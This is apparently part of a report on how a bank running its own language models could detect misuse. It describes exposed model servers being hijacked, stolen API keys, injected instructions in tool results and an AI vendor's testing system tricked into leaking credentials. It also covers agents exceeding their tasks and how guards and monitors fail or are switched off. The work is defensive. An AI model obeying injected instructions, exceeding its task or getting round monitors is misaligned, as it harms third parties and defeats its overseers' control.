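The bank's public chatbot takes prompts from people the bank doesn't employ and may not be able to identify. The evidence here is descriptive and includes no counts. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, scanned about a million services on hosts with names such as "ai" or "llm" for the security company Intruder. Many were support chatbots for company websites, and these had sound guardrails. Others were general-purpose chatbots that let anyone choose among models. Marr reports that people now use company chatbots to reach better models without paying or having the requests tied to their own accounts.

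*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) also lists customer-support and sales chatbots without sign-in or rate limits among the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and they don't say how many chatbots were affected.

A chatbot can do more harm if it has access to other systems. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who slipped instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which revealed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. The bank can reduce this risk without reading prompts if it gives the public chatbot no valuable credentials.

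An API provider could detect a customer who used an organization's chatbot to write scam messages. If the organization hosts the model itself, the team that runs the chatbot is most likely to notice, but it would probably monitor how many questions the chatbot answers and how fast. The team might spot a customer who sends thousands of requests but not one who asks for two scam messages. If the chatbot is on a public page with no sign-in, the organization may be able to identify the customer only by IP address, even with a complete log.

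### Outsiders with stolen credentials

Anthropic's September 2026 report documents the theft of AI keys by people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. They collected the keys during several break-ins, and some of a target company's keys came from its software vendors. They used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed a digital-identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

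A thief can sell a key, use it to run work at the owner's expense, or make requests that appear to come from the owner. The politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys for a month had software that switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests.

How often thieves use stolen keys is unknown, but there is some evidence on how often keys leak. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026), who works for the security company Intezer, searched files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The files contained 647 different keys for AI services, mostly inside Android apps, but only three still worked when Fishbein tested them with a harmless request. Fishbein thinks the likely reason is that providers search for their own keys and cancel them, although many of the files were old and the owners may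 have replaced the keys. A self-hosting bank issues its own keys, so it would have to find and cancel any that a developer published by mistake.

The signs of a theft would reach different people in the two arrangements:

| Sign of theft | Provider runs the model | Bank runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from an unfamiliar address | The provider can see them; the bank usually can't | The bank can see them in its gateway or firewall logs |
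| A sudden rise in use | The provider's usage data and the bank's bill | Token counts and GPU load, but no bill |
| Work unlike the owner's | The provider's classifiers, and its reviewers if it keeps the text | Only if the bank stores prompts and checks them |
| A link to other victims | The provider can compare accounts | The bank has only its own traffic |

A thief who sent 2,000 requests a day would add only 2% to the bank's 100,000, too little to notice in a daily total. If the thief sent them between midnight and six in the morning, they would stand out, because the bank's staff send almost none at night. The gateway's default log is enough for this check, which needs only request times and counts.

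Self-hosting has an advantage when keys are stolen. A provider's API key typically works from anywhere, but a key to an internal server is useless to someone who can't reach the server. If the bank had given a software vendor a key to an internal server, thieves who took it from the vendor would still have needed a way into the bank's network.

The gateway then becomes a more attractive target, especially if the bank uses it for both its own model and some outside APIs. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to steal the master key and the keys for every connected provider from decoy LiteLLM gateways. Attackers also began using another LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. The bank therefore has to patch its gateway quickly, because an intruder could use it to access everyone's recorded requests.

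### Strangers who find an unprotected server

An exposed server is one that anyone on the internet can reach. Researchers have mostly counted exposed servers running Ollama, which has no built-in authentication. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a popular way to package software, open it to other machines.

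The most careful count is in *Ollama in the Wild*. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned Ollama's usual port on every IPv4 address (the older, shorter kind of internet address) each day for a year. They found 152,137 exposed addresses in total but an average of only 13,254 on any one day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 10% appeared on at least 90 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a project with the scanning company Censys, reports a total of 175,108 over 293 days. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a single count from February 2026.

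In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for 15 kinds of AI software.

| Count | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | Search-engine entries for 15 kinds of AI software | 320,102, of which 155,423 were for Ollama |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | All Ollama hosts seen | 175,108 |
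| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | All Ollama addresses seen | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same year | Ollama addresses on an average day | 13,254 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers open without credentials | About 12,000 |
| Marr | Not stated | Ollama servers that answered "Hello" | 1,652 of more than 5,200 |
| Fishbein | Published June 2026 | Hosts scanned on 11 platforms, all with some open servers | About 4,500 |

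Hou and colleagues' search found 155,423 entries, while Xu and colleagues' highest daily count, recorded five days later, was 16,821. Part of the gap probably comes from duplicates, since one machine can have many entries in a search engine. For example, 6,206 of the entries Hou and colleagues found belonged to a single domain that ran on two addresses. Xu and colleagues also missed servers on unusual ports and may have counted one server several times over the year if its address changed. Their daily average is the best available estimate of how many Ollama servers are exposed at any moment, though it is probably somewhat low.

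These counts don't show how likely the bank is to expose a server, because nobody knows how many servers are safely hidden or who owns the exposed ones. Of the addresses that Xu and colleagues could classify, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies, whose customers include both businesses and hobbyists.

Whether a server requires authentication seems to depend heavily on its software. In Hou and colleagues' samples, 309 of 384 Ollama servers answered requests without authentication, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM servers. The bank's main system would probably run on vLLM behind a gateway, so the likelier weak point is a test copy of Ollama that a developer set up and forgot. Xu and colleagues also found that owners rarely maintain exposed servers. For five known security flaws, owners had updated at most 2.9% of the affected servers in place by the end of the study.

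Large organizations make this mistake. SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig detects AI-assisted malware exploiting Open WebUI misconfigurations* (2025) describes a customer of the security company Sysdig that accidentally exposed a training system to the internet with administrator rights and no password. Attackers used it to deploy malware written with the help of an AI model.

Researchers use decoy servers (honeypots) to measure how quickly strangers arrive. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses with four imitation Ollama servers over 84 days. Most were automated checks to identify the server and its models, and one address sent more than a fifth of the total. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a probe that always sends the question in the title, and concludes that the senders are looking for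 open models "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

Security companies' decoys have recorded similar attention. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions in about four months, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers adapting their tools to each program. Decoys show that strangers will find an open server, but not how many real servers they go on to use. Fishbein's scan comes closer to measuring that, with signs of a break-in on 14 servers running LocalAI, another self-hosting program. Those were about a fifth of the open LocalAI servers. A stranger who only sent prompts would have left no such signs, so the share that strangers have used could be higher.

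Some hijackers sell access to the models they find. Cohen and Fogel describe a campaign that produced 35,000 attack sessions on their decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. A website linked to the campaign resold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The attackers usually tested a server two to eight hours after public scanners had found it, so the half of addresses in Xu and colleagues' study that stayed up for five days or fewer could still have been online long enough to be attacked.

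Other strangers use the server to attack third parties. Zenity found someone running an automated hacking agent through one of its decoys against a live French shopping site, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig observed a tool using an open Ollama server for about eight and a half hours to plan and test break-ins. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that all the targets were on private practice networks and that the user's purpose was unclear. If someone used the bank's forgotten server this way, the bank could be supplying the computing power for an attack on another company.

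Clark points out that the owner of such a server would see an open port and higher computing use, but not the attack itself. No provider would see it either, unless the server passed requests on to a commercial model. Marr found 518 models on exposed servers that did so. In those cases the provider might recognize the misuse, and the owner may notice the bill.

### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent can break the bank's rules even when nobody intends harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in ordinary office work. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows that a model can go far beyond its task, but it came out of a hacking test and is a poor guide to how an agent that files expense claims would behave.

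The available evidence comes from constructed tests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks in which the model can't see the fact that makes an action forbidden. Suppose a bank employee tells an agent to send takeover papers to the outside lawyers, one of whom left the case last week. The request and the papers look normal, and only the bank's access records show that the lawyer should no longer receive them. Current models committed violations on some of these tasks and also failed some of the harmless tasks used for comparison. The benchmark deliberately includes many traps, so its results don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

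A provider's monitor for runaway agents, such as OpenAI's, would have no basis for flagging the message to the lawyer. The bank has the access records, so it could check each action against them before the agent carries it out. A self-hosted deployment could therefore catch this kind of mistake better than a provider's monitoring, but only if the bank connects the agent to those records and logs the agent's actions.

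### What ordinary security closes

Authentication and network limits stop most strangers, because they look for servers that accept requests from anyone. These controls do much less to prevent misuse by people and software that the bank has deliberately given access.

| Source | Authentication | Network limits | Quotas | What someone still has to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Identifies the user | Little effect | Little effect | Prompts and responses, for nearly all misuse |
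| Customers | Identifies the user, if they sign in | Little effect on a public product | Stop heavy free use | Harmful requests in normal numbers |
| Stolen credentials | Accepts a valid key | Stop use from outside | Limit heavy use | Light use from inside the network |
| Strangers | Stops most | Stop most | Limit the damage | Very little, once the server is closed |
| Agents | Identifies the agent | Limit what it can reach | Stop endless loops | Actions, checked against the task and access records |

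Quotas would let the bank stop some misuse without reading content. Its staff send about 20 requests a day each, so a daily limit of 200 would rarely interrupt anyone who uses the model for chat. An agent like the one aimed at the French shop would reach the limit a tenth of the way through its 2,000 steps, if each step took one request. The employee's fifty attempts at a login page would stay under the limit. Staff who use agents that need 50 requests per task would reach it after four tasks, so the bank would have to give them a higher limit, and anyone who stole one of their keys would get the higher limit too.

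## Building misuse detection in house

A complete log lets the bank investigate the fake login page after a rival complains. To notice it sooner, the bank needs software that checks requests as they arrive or soon afterwards, and people who investigate what it flags. The security team has to choose what to detect, screen each request, link requests over time, set thresholds, test the system and staff the alert queue. The team will probably repeat these steps, because the number of alerts its staff can read limits how sensitive the software can be.

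### Choosing what to detect

The team should first write a list of the uses it wants to find. The bank's list might include copies of other companies' login pages, messages that impersonate another organization, malware and sexual material involving children. The takeover summary doesn't belong on the list, because its text is the same whether or not the reader is allowed to see it.

The list affects which guard model the bank should use. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or acceptable. Some guards, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, learn a fixed set of categories in training. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes another guard of this kind, which the AI company Reflection released in November. Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian, classify text according to a policy that the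 customer writes.

A fixed-category guard takes less work to set up and less computing power, but it does badly on rules it never learned. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested a mid-sized Qwen3Guard on rules written by users, and it caught 27% of violations in one set and 2% in another. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of them, while gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, detected 50.5%. The AdaGuard paper presents a competing guard, which could bias its test, but both results suggest that the bank needs a guard that can read the bank's own rules.

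OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends written policies when a harm is changing quickly, when the subject is nuanced, or when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. The last condition applies to the bank, which has very few examples of staff making fake login pages. But written policies don't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that when the models had to apply several policies at once, the smaller version was right on 43.6% of items and the larger on 46.3%. The bank would probably do better with a few short policies than with its whole staff handbook.

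The policy should also define what staff may do. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a policy that distinguishes asking for help with harm from mentioning a sensitive subject for education, news or defense. Under a rule like that, a fraud analyst could ask how fake login pages work, but asking for a working page that forwards passwords would violate it.

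The list of misuse categories probably needs revising if one department's normal work sets off most of the alerts. If a category produces no alerts for months, either nobody has misused the model in that way or the guard can't recognize the misuse. The team can send test requests to check whether the guard recognizes it.

### Screening each request

The bank can check a prompt before the model answers, check the response before the user sees it, or check both later from the log. Blocking a bad prompt avoids running the model on it. Checking the response catches more disguised requests, but staff may have to wait for the check to finish before they see the text.

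The bank could check the log overnight, when its GPUs are mostly idle, without delaying anyone. But by morning, the employee would have had the page for hours. The bank could block a few clear-cut categories immediately and leave the rest to the nightly check. Ovalle and colleagues built their guard for log review.

**Which guard to use.** *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts. The table gives five of the results. Precision is the share of a guard's flags that were correct. Memory figures are approximate.

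| Guard model | What it takes as input | Harms it covers | GPU memory for the weights | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | Prompts and responses | 10 fixed categories | 8 GB | 84% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B (NVIDIA) | Prompts and responses, with a category list | 23 categories | 16 GB | 77% | 75% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | A conversation and criteria the customer writes | Whatever the criteria name | 16 GB | 69% | 77% |
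| Llama Guard 4, 12B (Meta) | Prompts and responses | 14 categories; the customer can replace the list | 24 GB | 33% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Text and a policy the customer writes | Whatever the policy names | 16 GB | 25% | 81% |

This ranking is a poor guide for the bank because the test left out cybercrime, fraud and weapons, which are most of what the bank wants to find. Most of the prompts were sentences that an automated tool had scored for toxicity, so a crude insult counted as harmful. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of the profanity, so its low total is partly due to the test's broad definition of harm.

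Other tests rank the same guards differently. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 84.7 out of 100 across languages, close to the 87.1 of the largest Qwen3Guard on its looser setting. Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.3, and it also did poorly in *RealGuard* (2026), where it caught 53% of harmful responses. Both tests come from developers of competing guards, but Llama Guard 4 has done badly often enough that the bank should probably try other guards first.

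A guard's settings can matter as much as the choice of guard. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial," for borderline content. Harsh and colleagues counted that label as harmful. Counting it as safe would have cut recall from 84% to 47% and raised precision from 69% to 89%.

**False alarms.** Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the harmless prompts in the same test. *Exstill* (2026), which also presents a competing guard, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. Ordinary contract summaries would set off far fewer alarms, because the harmless items in such tests often resemble harmful ones. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of the harmless items in one set, but that set seems especially hard, since Semalith's own classifier flagged 47.4% of them. Granite Guardian did better on GuardBench, a benchmark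 from the European Commission's research center, where older versions held six of the top ten places, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

Ovalle and colleagues made a more useful comparison by limiting every guard to flagging at most 5% of harmless items. Under that limit, their guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next best model. The gap was wider for responses, at 93.2% to 65.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, had nearly matched the new guard on a standard accuracy score, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the limit. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold removes many real violations along with the false alarms.

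Ovalle and colleagues tested their guard on their own dataset, using categories it had been trained on, which probably inflated its scores. On requests for hacking help, the guard scored 76.3%, below the best competitor's 80.6%. It works only in English and doesn't yet cover agents' tool calls.

**Computing needs.** The guard has to read everything that the main model reads and writes. By the earlier storage estimates, that is 250 million tokens a day if staff mostly have short chats, or 2 billion if they work with long documents. Reading a 1,000-token policy with each request adds another 100 million a day, though the serving software can reuse some of that work. According to TechInformed, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, but computing needs and delay can rule out running it on everything. Ovalle and colleagues' guard needs an 80 GB GPU. In their test, the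 other dedicated guards used about 2 to 3 times as much computing power per item as that guard, and the general-purpose models used 5 to 14 times as much.

A small guard model on one or two GPUs could probably cover the bank's short chats. Running gpt-oss-safeguard only on the chats that the small model flags would let the bank apply written policies at a fraction of the cost of running it on every chat.

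### Linking requests over time

If the employee spreads the work on the fake login page over three requests in a week, a guard that checks one request at a time is unlikely to flag any of them. The bank can connect the three requests more easily than a provider can, because the bank's log includes the employee's staff number.

The cheapest method is to count flags per person. This would catch someone who tries fifty times to break into a login page, but not someone who makes three requests that look innocent separately and are harmful together. A second method has a model read the person's whole history. A third keeps a short list of the most suspicious fragments from each person's sessions and has a model judge only those.

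*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three judges: one read a single session at a time, one read the full log, and one read at most 50 saved fragments. The first two lost about half their recall on attacks rewritten so that each session revealed less. The full log fit well within the model's context window, so length alone didn't cause that judge's drop. Only the judge that read saved fragments kept its recall on both sets of attacks.

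The test had 54 scenarios in each set and used only Claude models as judges. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, presents it as a first look. For the bank, saving a few fragments would be less intrusive than rereading everyone's history each night, but it would also create a file of suspicions about named employees, which the bank would have to guard closely.

#### The October 2026 benchmark

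In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on longer sequences within one conversation. They built 6,219 simulated transcripts of a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools.

| Type of transcript | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Split-up requests | 1,165 | In 582, the user breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps; the other 583 are harmless |
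| Split-up requests with distractions | 582 | The same harmful goals, with unrelated harmless requests mixed in |
| Refusals | 1,644 | Copies of harmful transcripts that end with the agent refusing |
| Injected instructions | 2,828 | A tool result, such as an email, contains an attacker's instructions; the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores them in 947 |

In one transcript, the agent drafts an email that tricks a company's staff into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it sets out to send the email. It then collects the replies, logs in with a stolen password, and at message 68 sends the data to the attacker. Pramod and colleagues counted the monitor as on time only if its first alert fell between those two messages.

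The study compared 17 monitors. Fourteen were ways of prompting a general-purpose model to score how suspicious each step was, and the other three were Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 run with each of two category lists. The table shows six of them, the first three of which use Google's Gemma 4. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns show the share of harmful transcripts caught, and the share caught on time, when the monitor may flag up to 10% of harmless ones.

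| Monitor | Split-up requests: AUC | Caught | On time | Injected instructions: AUC | Caught | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the current message | 0.909 | 80.7% | 35.0% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the intent of the tasks | 0.961 | 97.5% | 15.4% | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's latest action | 0.953 | 95.3% | 45.7% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
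| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 41.6% | 0.803 | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's categories | 0.928 | 89.5% | 45.9% | 0.802 | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 69.3% | 26.8% | 0.634 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

The second monitor failed on injected instructions because the attacker's text appears in all of those transcripts, even where the agent ignored it. A monitor that checks the agent's actions can tell whether the agent followed the instructions. If the bank's agents read outside email, its monitor should therefore check their actions.

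The bank should care less about the on-time scores. Nearly all the badly timed alerts came too early, and most of the early ones that Pramod and colleagues examined flagged preparation, such as drafting the phishing email. An early alert is a problem if it automatically stops an agent, but an investigator would usually welcome it.

Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, most monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts, and those that judged the whole conversation usually flagged more than 80%. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. But the bank would want to know about many of them, since an employee whose requests keep being refused may look for help elsewhere.

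A more serious limitation is the 10% allowance for false alarms. If the bank's 100,000 requests made up 10,000 conversations, a monitor could flag 1,000 harmless ones a day and stay within that limit. Pramod and colleagues report that with a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest possible score. The transcripts are also synthetic, and the results don't show how well monitors would detect someone trying to evade them.

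The guards have another weakness with agents. Qwen3Guard's standard input format drops messages from tools without warning, so the guard doesn't check what the tools returned unless an administrator converts those messages. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, found that guards trained on chats scored 16 to 33 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall and precision when judging whole agent runs, while GPT-5.4 scored 84.

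Reading the whole conversation at every step also takes more compute, because the monitor rereads the earlier messages each time. A small model can do some of this work. On split-up requests, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injected instructions, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest one.

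### Setting thresholds

Most guards can produce a score, and the threshold is the score at which the bank raises an alert. The right threshold depends on how rare misuse is. The table is based on an assumed 100,000 requests a day and a detector that catches 90% of harmful ones.

| Share of requests that are harmful | False-positive rate | Harmful requests at the bank | True alerts | False alerts a day |
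|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 a day | About 1 a day | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | About 1 a day | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 111 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 111 days | 100 |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones for a company like the bank. Keeping recall at 90% in the table when the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% is also optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally misses more harmful requests. The best guard in Ovalle and colleagues' test caught less than 80% of harmful requests even at a 5% false-positive rate.

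At the lower rate, a provider that handles a billion requests a day would receive 100 harmful ones daily, as many as the bank would in 27 years. With the same detector, its alerts would be true as rarely as the bank's, so size alone doesn't make alerts more accurate. But the provider can compare two thresholds on the real cases its investigators find, while the bank receives only three or four harmful requests a year. Even if the bank knew about four cases and had caught all of them, its true recall could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence.

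The bank can still measure how often it flags harmless requests. Nearly all its traffic is harmless, so it can score an ordinary day's requests and choose the threshold that flags 100 of them. It can't learn from its own traffic how many harmful requests that threshold misses.

There are several ways to cut false alerts without simply raising the threshold:

- **Check the riskiest requests most closely.** *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to important decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. If 2,000 of the bank's daily requests produced web forms, code that sends data elsewhere or email to outsiders, a 1% false-positive rate on those would mean 20 false alerts instead of 1,000. The bank would miss misuse that took any other form.
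- **Add a second check.** A slower model could reread 1,000 alerts and dismiss 90% of the false ones, leaving 100. If it also dismissed one true alert in ten, overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two models tend to make some of the same mistakes.
- **Count alerts by person.** At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an employee who sends 20 harmless requests has about a one-in-a-million chance of setting off three false alerts in a day. Across 5,000 staff, a three-alert rule would wrongly pick someone out once or twice a year, while fifty attempts at a login page would easily trigger it. At 1%, the rule would pick out about five innocent people a day. False alerts also cluster, so a fraud analyst might set off ten in a morning.

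Keyword rules are a simple way to detect misuse, but they can raise many false alerts. In *StepShield* (2026), a test on AI agents that go beyond their instructions, pattern rules caught 86% of the bad runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. A model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the bad runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. If 8.1% of runs are bad, as *StepShield* assumes, 60% of the judge's alerts would be true. If only one run in 100,000 were bad, the same judge would raise about 5,900 false alerts for every true one.

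The bank also shouldn't read a guard's score as a probability. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested general-purpose models as moderators on seven sets of items and found that on average they were 94% confident but right only 74% of the time. A simple statistical correction brought the scores much closer to the models' actual accuracy without changing which items they flagged. Sending the least confident half of the decisions to people left an average error rate of 15% on the rest, compared with 26% across all decisions. The bank can't have people read 50,000 requests a day, but it can use corrected scores to decide which alerts they read first.

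### Testing the system

Because the bank will see so few real cases, its security team has to invent them. The team can write requests that break each rule and send them through the same chat window that staff use, which tests the gateway, the guard and the alert queue together. If the system catches 27 of 30 test requests, its true recall on requests of that kind could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The team would need about 140 requests to narrow that range to within five points either way.

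Each harmful test request should be paired with a harmless one that looks similar. For example, a request for a fake bank login page could be paired with a request for a login page for the bank's own website. Without the harmless requests, a guard that flags every mention of a password would score well. The false-positive rate should still be measured on ordinary traffic, because the harmless test requests are deliberately difficult.

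Public benchmarks can help the team rule out weak guards but not choose among strong ones. Ovalle and colleagues found that many models now score above 95% on several of these benchmarks. People also disagree about what counts as harmful. The panel of models that labeled Ovalle and colleagues' training data matched the majority of three human reviewers on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Because labels are this uncertain, a published benchmark can't reliably show whether a guard's false-positive rate is 0.1% or 1%, so the bank needs people to review a sample of its own flagged traffic.

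A misuse monitor can fail without anyone noticing. When Pramod and colleagues ran one monitor with its model's default settings, the model used up its output limit on reasoning before giving a score. The software recorded the lowest suspicion score each time, so the monitor appeared to work while doing no better than chance. With the reasoning switched off, its AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.967, and the number of different scores it produced rose from 10 to 303. The bank can check the number of different scores every day without knowing which requests are harmful.

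The team should repeat its tests whenever someone changes the main model, the guard, the policy or the gateway. It should also change the test requests regularly, because a guard tuned until it passes the same 140 requests may still misjudge requests that employees word differently. The harder problem is that the team can only write attacks it has thought of, while a provider can test against methods its investigators have seen criminals use.

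### Staffing the alert queue

If an analyst needs five minutes to read an alert and the conversation around it, 100 alerts take one person a little over eight hours, a full working day. Reviewing a thousand in a day would take at least eleven people. For most banks, this staffing cost will probably determine the alert threshold.

Even a manageable queue is hard to staff well. If one request in 10 million is harmful and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, an analyst would close about 11,000 false alerts for every true one, and anyone doing that would start to skim. The bank can counter this by mixing in alerts from its test requests and recording how many the analysts catch, which also gives them practice. It can also have a model write a short summary of each alert, as providers do, although the analyst should still be able to open the original text.

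The team also needs rules for responding to alerts. An analyst may need the power to suspend an employee's access within minutes to stop a customer list from leaving the bank, but a person's job shouldn't depend on one analyst's reading of one prompt. The employee's own manager is a poor choice of reviewer because the manager may be involved in the misuse or curious about other things in the log. If the bank reviews alerts only in office hours, nobody will respond to an overnight theft until morning, so the most serious categories need someone on call.

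Warning signs include a growing backlog, alerts closed within seconds, and analysts who miss planted alerts. If the backlog keeps growing, raising the alert threshold is better than leaving alerts unread, because the bank then knows what it has chosen not to check.

### Who can switch the safeguards off

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to a model itself can trivially disable filters outside it. At the bank, the people with that access are mainly the administrators.

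| Person | What they can do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a chat window | Reword requests, or use another service at home | Repeated refusals or alerts, until they leave the bank's system |
| Employee who can reach the model server directly | Send requests that bypass the gateway and the guard | The server counts more requests than the gateway does |
| Administrator | Turn off the guard, raise the threshold or load a version without refusal training | Test requests stop producing alerts; the settings log or weights fingerprint changes |
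| Senior manager | Order the team to stop, or cut its staff | An internal auditor or a regulator, if either looks |

The best protection against a dishonest administrator is to have a different team run the guard and store its alerts. That team could also send a harmful test request every day at a random time. If no alert arrives within an hour, someone has switched the guard off or something has broken.

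None of this helps much against the people who run the bank, because they decide whether a self-hosted model is monitored at all. With an API, the provider controls the classifiers, and an ordinary customer can't turn them off.

### Does an in-house team know its users better?

An in-house team knows its users far better than a provider does, so it may need less evidence to recognize misuse. For example, if a bank employee asks for a login page and says it is for a training exercise, the bank's analyst can check whether the security team has scheduled one, while a provider sees only the claim. The analyst can also look up the employee's job and ask them about the request.

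The bank could use this knowledge to remove many false alerts. If 80 of the 100 daily alerts came from the fraud and security teams, whose normal work involves scam messages and attack code, the bank could send those to a separate reviewer who understands the work. It shouldn't exempt the teams from review, because they would then be the easiest place in the bank to prepare a real fraud.

Knowing the employee helps the analyst judge a flagged request, but it doesn't help the guard recognize an unfamiliar kind of attack. Familiarity can also mislead the analyst, who is likely to give a trusted colleague the benefit of the doubt. The bank knows almost nothing about a stranger using its public chatbot. A thief with an employee's password is worse, because the requests arrive with a real staff number and a plausible job title, and an analyst who checks only those may close the alert.

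## Whether compliance tools can stand in

The example bank already monitors its staff with compliance software, which banks buy to prevent data leaks, spot risky employees and keep the records that regulators ask for. Whether this software can replace the provider's misuse detection depends on what it looks for and whether it can read a self-hosted model's traffic.

### What each tool looks for

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data being sent where it shouldn't go, mostly by matching patterns. A typical rule for payment card numbers looks for 16 digits that pass a checksum, an arithmetic test that every real card number satisfies. One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so the rule usually requires a nearby word such as "expiry". When a rule matches, the software can log the event, warn the employee or block the transfer.

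Insider-risk software scores individual employees. It adds up activity such as mass downloads, printing and copying to personal storage, and gives it more weight when other facts, such as a resignation, make theft more likely.

Communication review checks messages for misconduct such as threats or harassment and passes suspicious ones to a reviewer. Some firms also read a random sample. Reading 1% of the bank's 100,000 daily requests at a minute each would take reviewers almost 17 hours a day. They would have only a 3% chance of reading any of the three requests that an employee used to build a fake login page.

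An audit log records who did what without evaluating it. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems and applies rules across them, so it can raise an alert when one account signs in from London and, twenty minutes later, from Singapore.

| Tool | What sets it off | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-loss prevention | Text or files that match a pattern for sensitive data | Adjusting rules, and helping staff whose work it blocks |
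| Insider-risk scoring | Unusual handling of data, often after an event such as a resignation | Analysts, and a feed of personnel data that staff may object to |
| Communication review | Threats, harassment, sexual content or shared secrets | Reviewers' time |
| Audit log | Nothing | Storage, which is cheap |
| Security event monitoring | Suspicious sign-ins, devices and network traffic | Fees that rise with the volume of logs, and analysts on call |

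Like guard models, all of these tools can miss things or raise false alarms. But a request for help in harming a stranger is not one of their usual triggers.

### Which AI systems Microsoft Purview covers

Microsoft Purview combines most of these tools, except security event monitoring, which Microsoft sells separately. Purview's visibility into an AI system depends on where the system runs.

| AI system | How Purview gets the prompts |
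|---|---|
| Microsoft's own assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Directly |
| Models on Microsoft's Foundry platform | Through a setting in the customer's Azure subscription |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise | Through connectors that copy conversations afterwards |
| Public chat sites | Mostly through a browser extension on the employee's computer |
| The bank's own application on a self-hosted model | Through code that the bank's developers add to the application |

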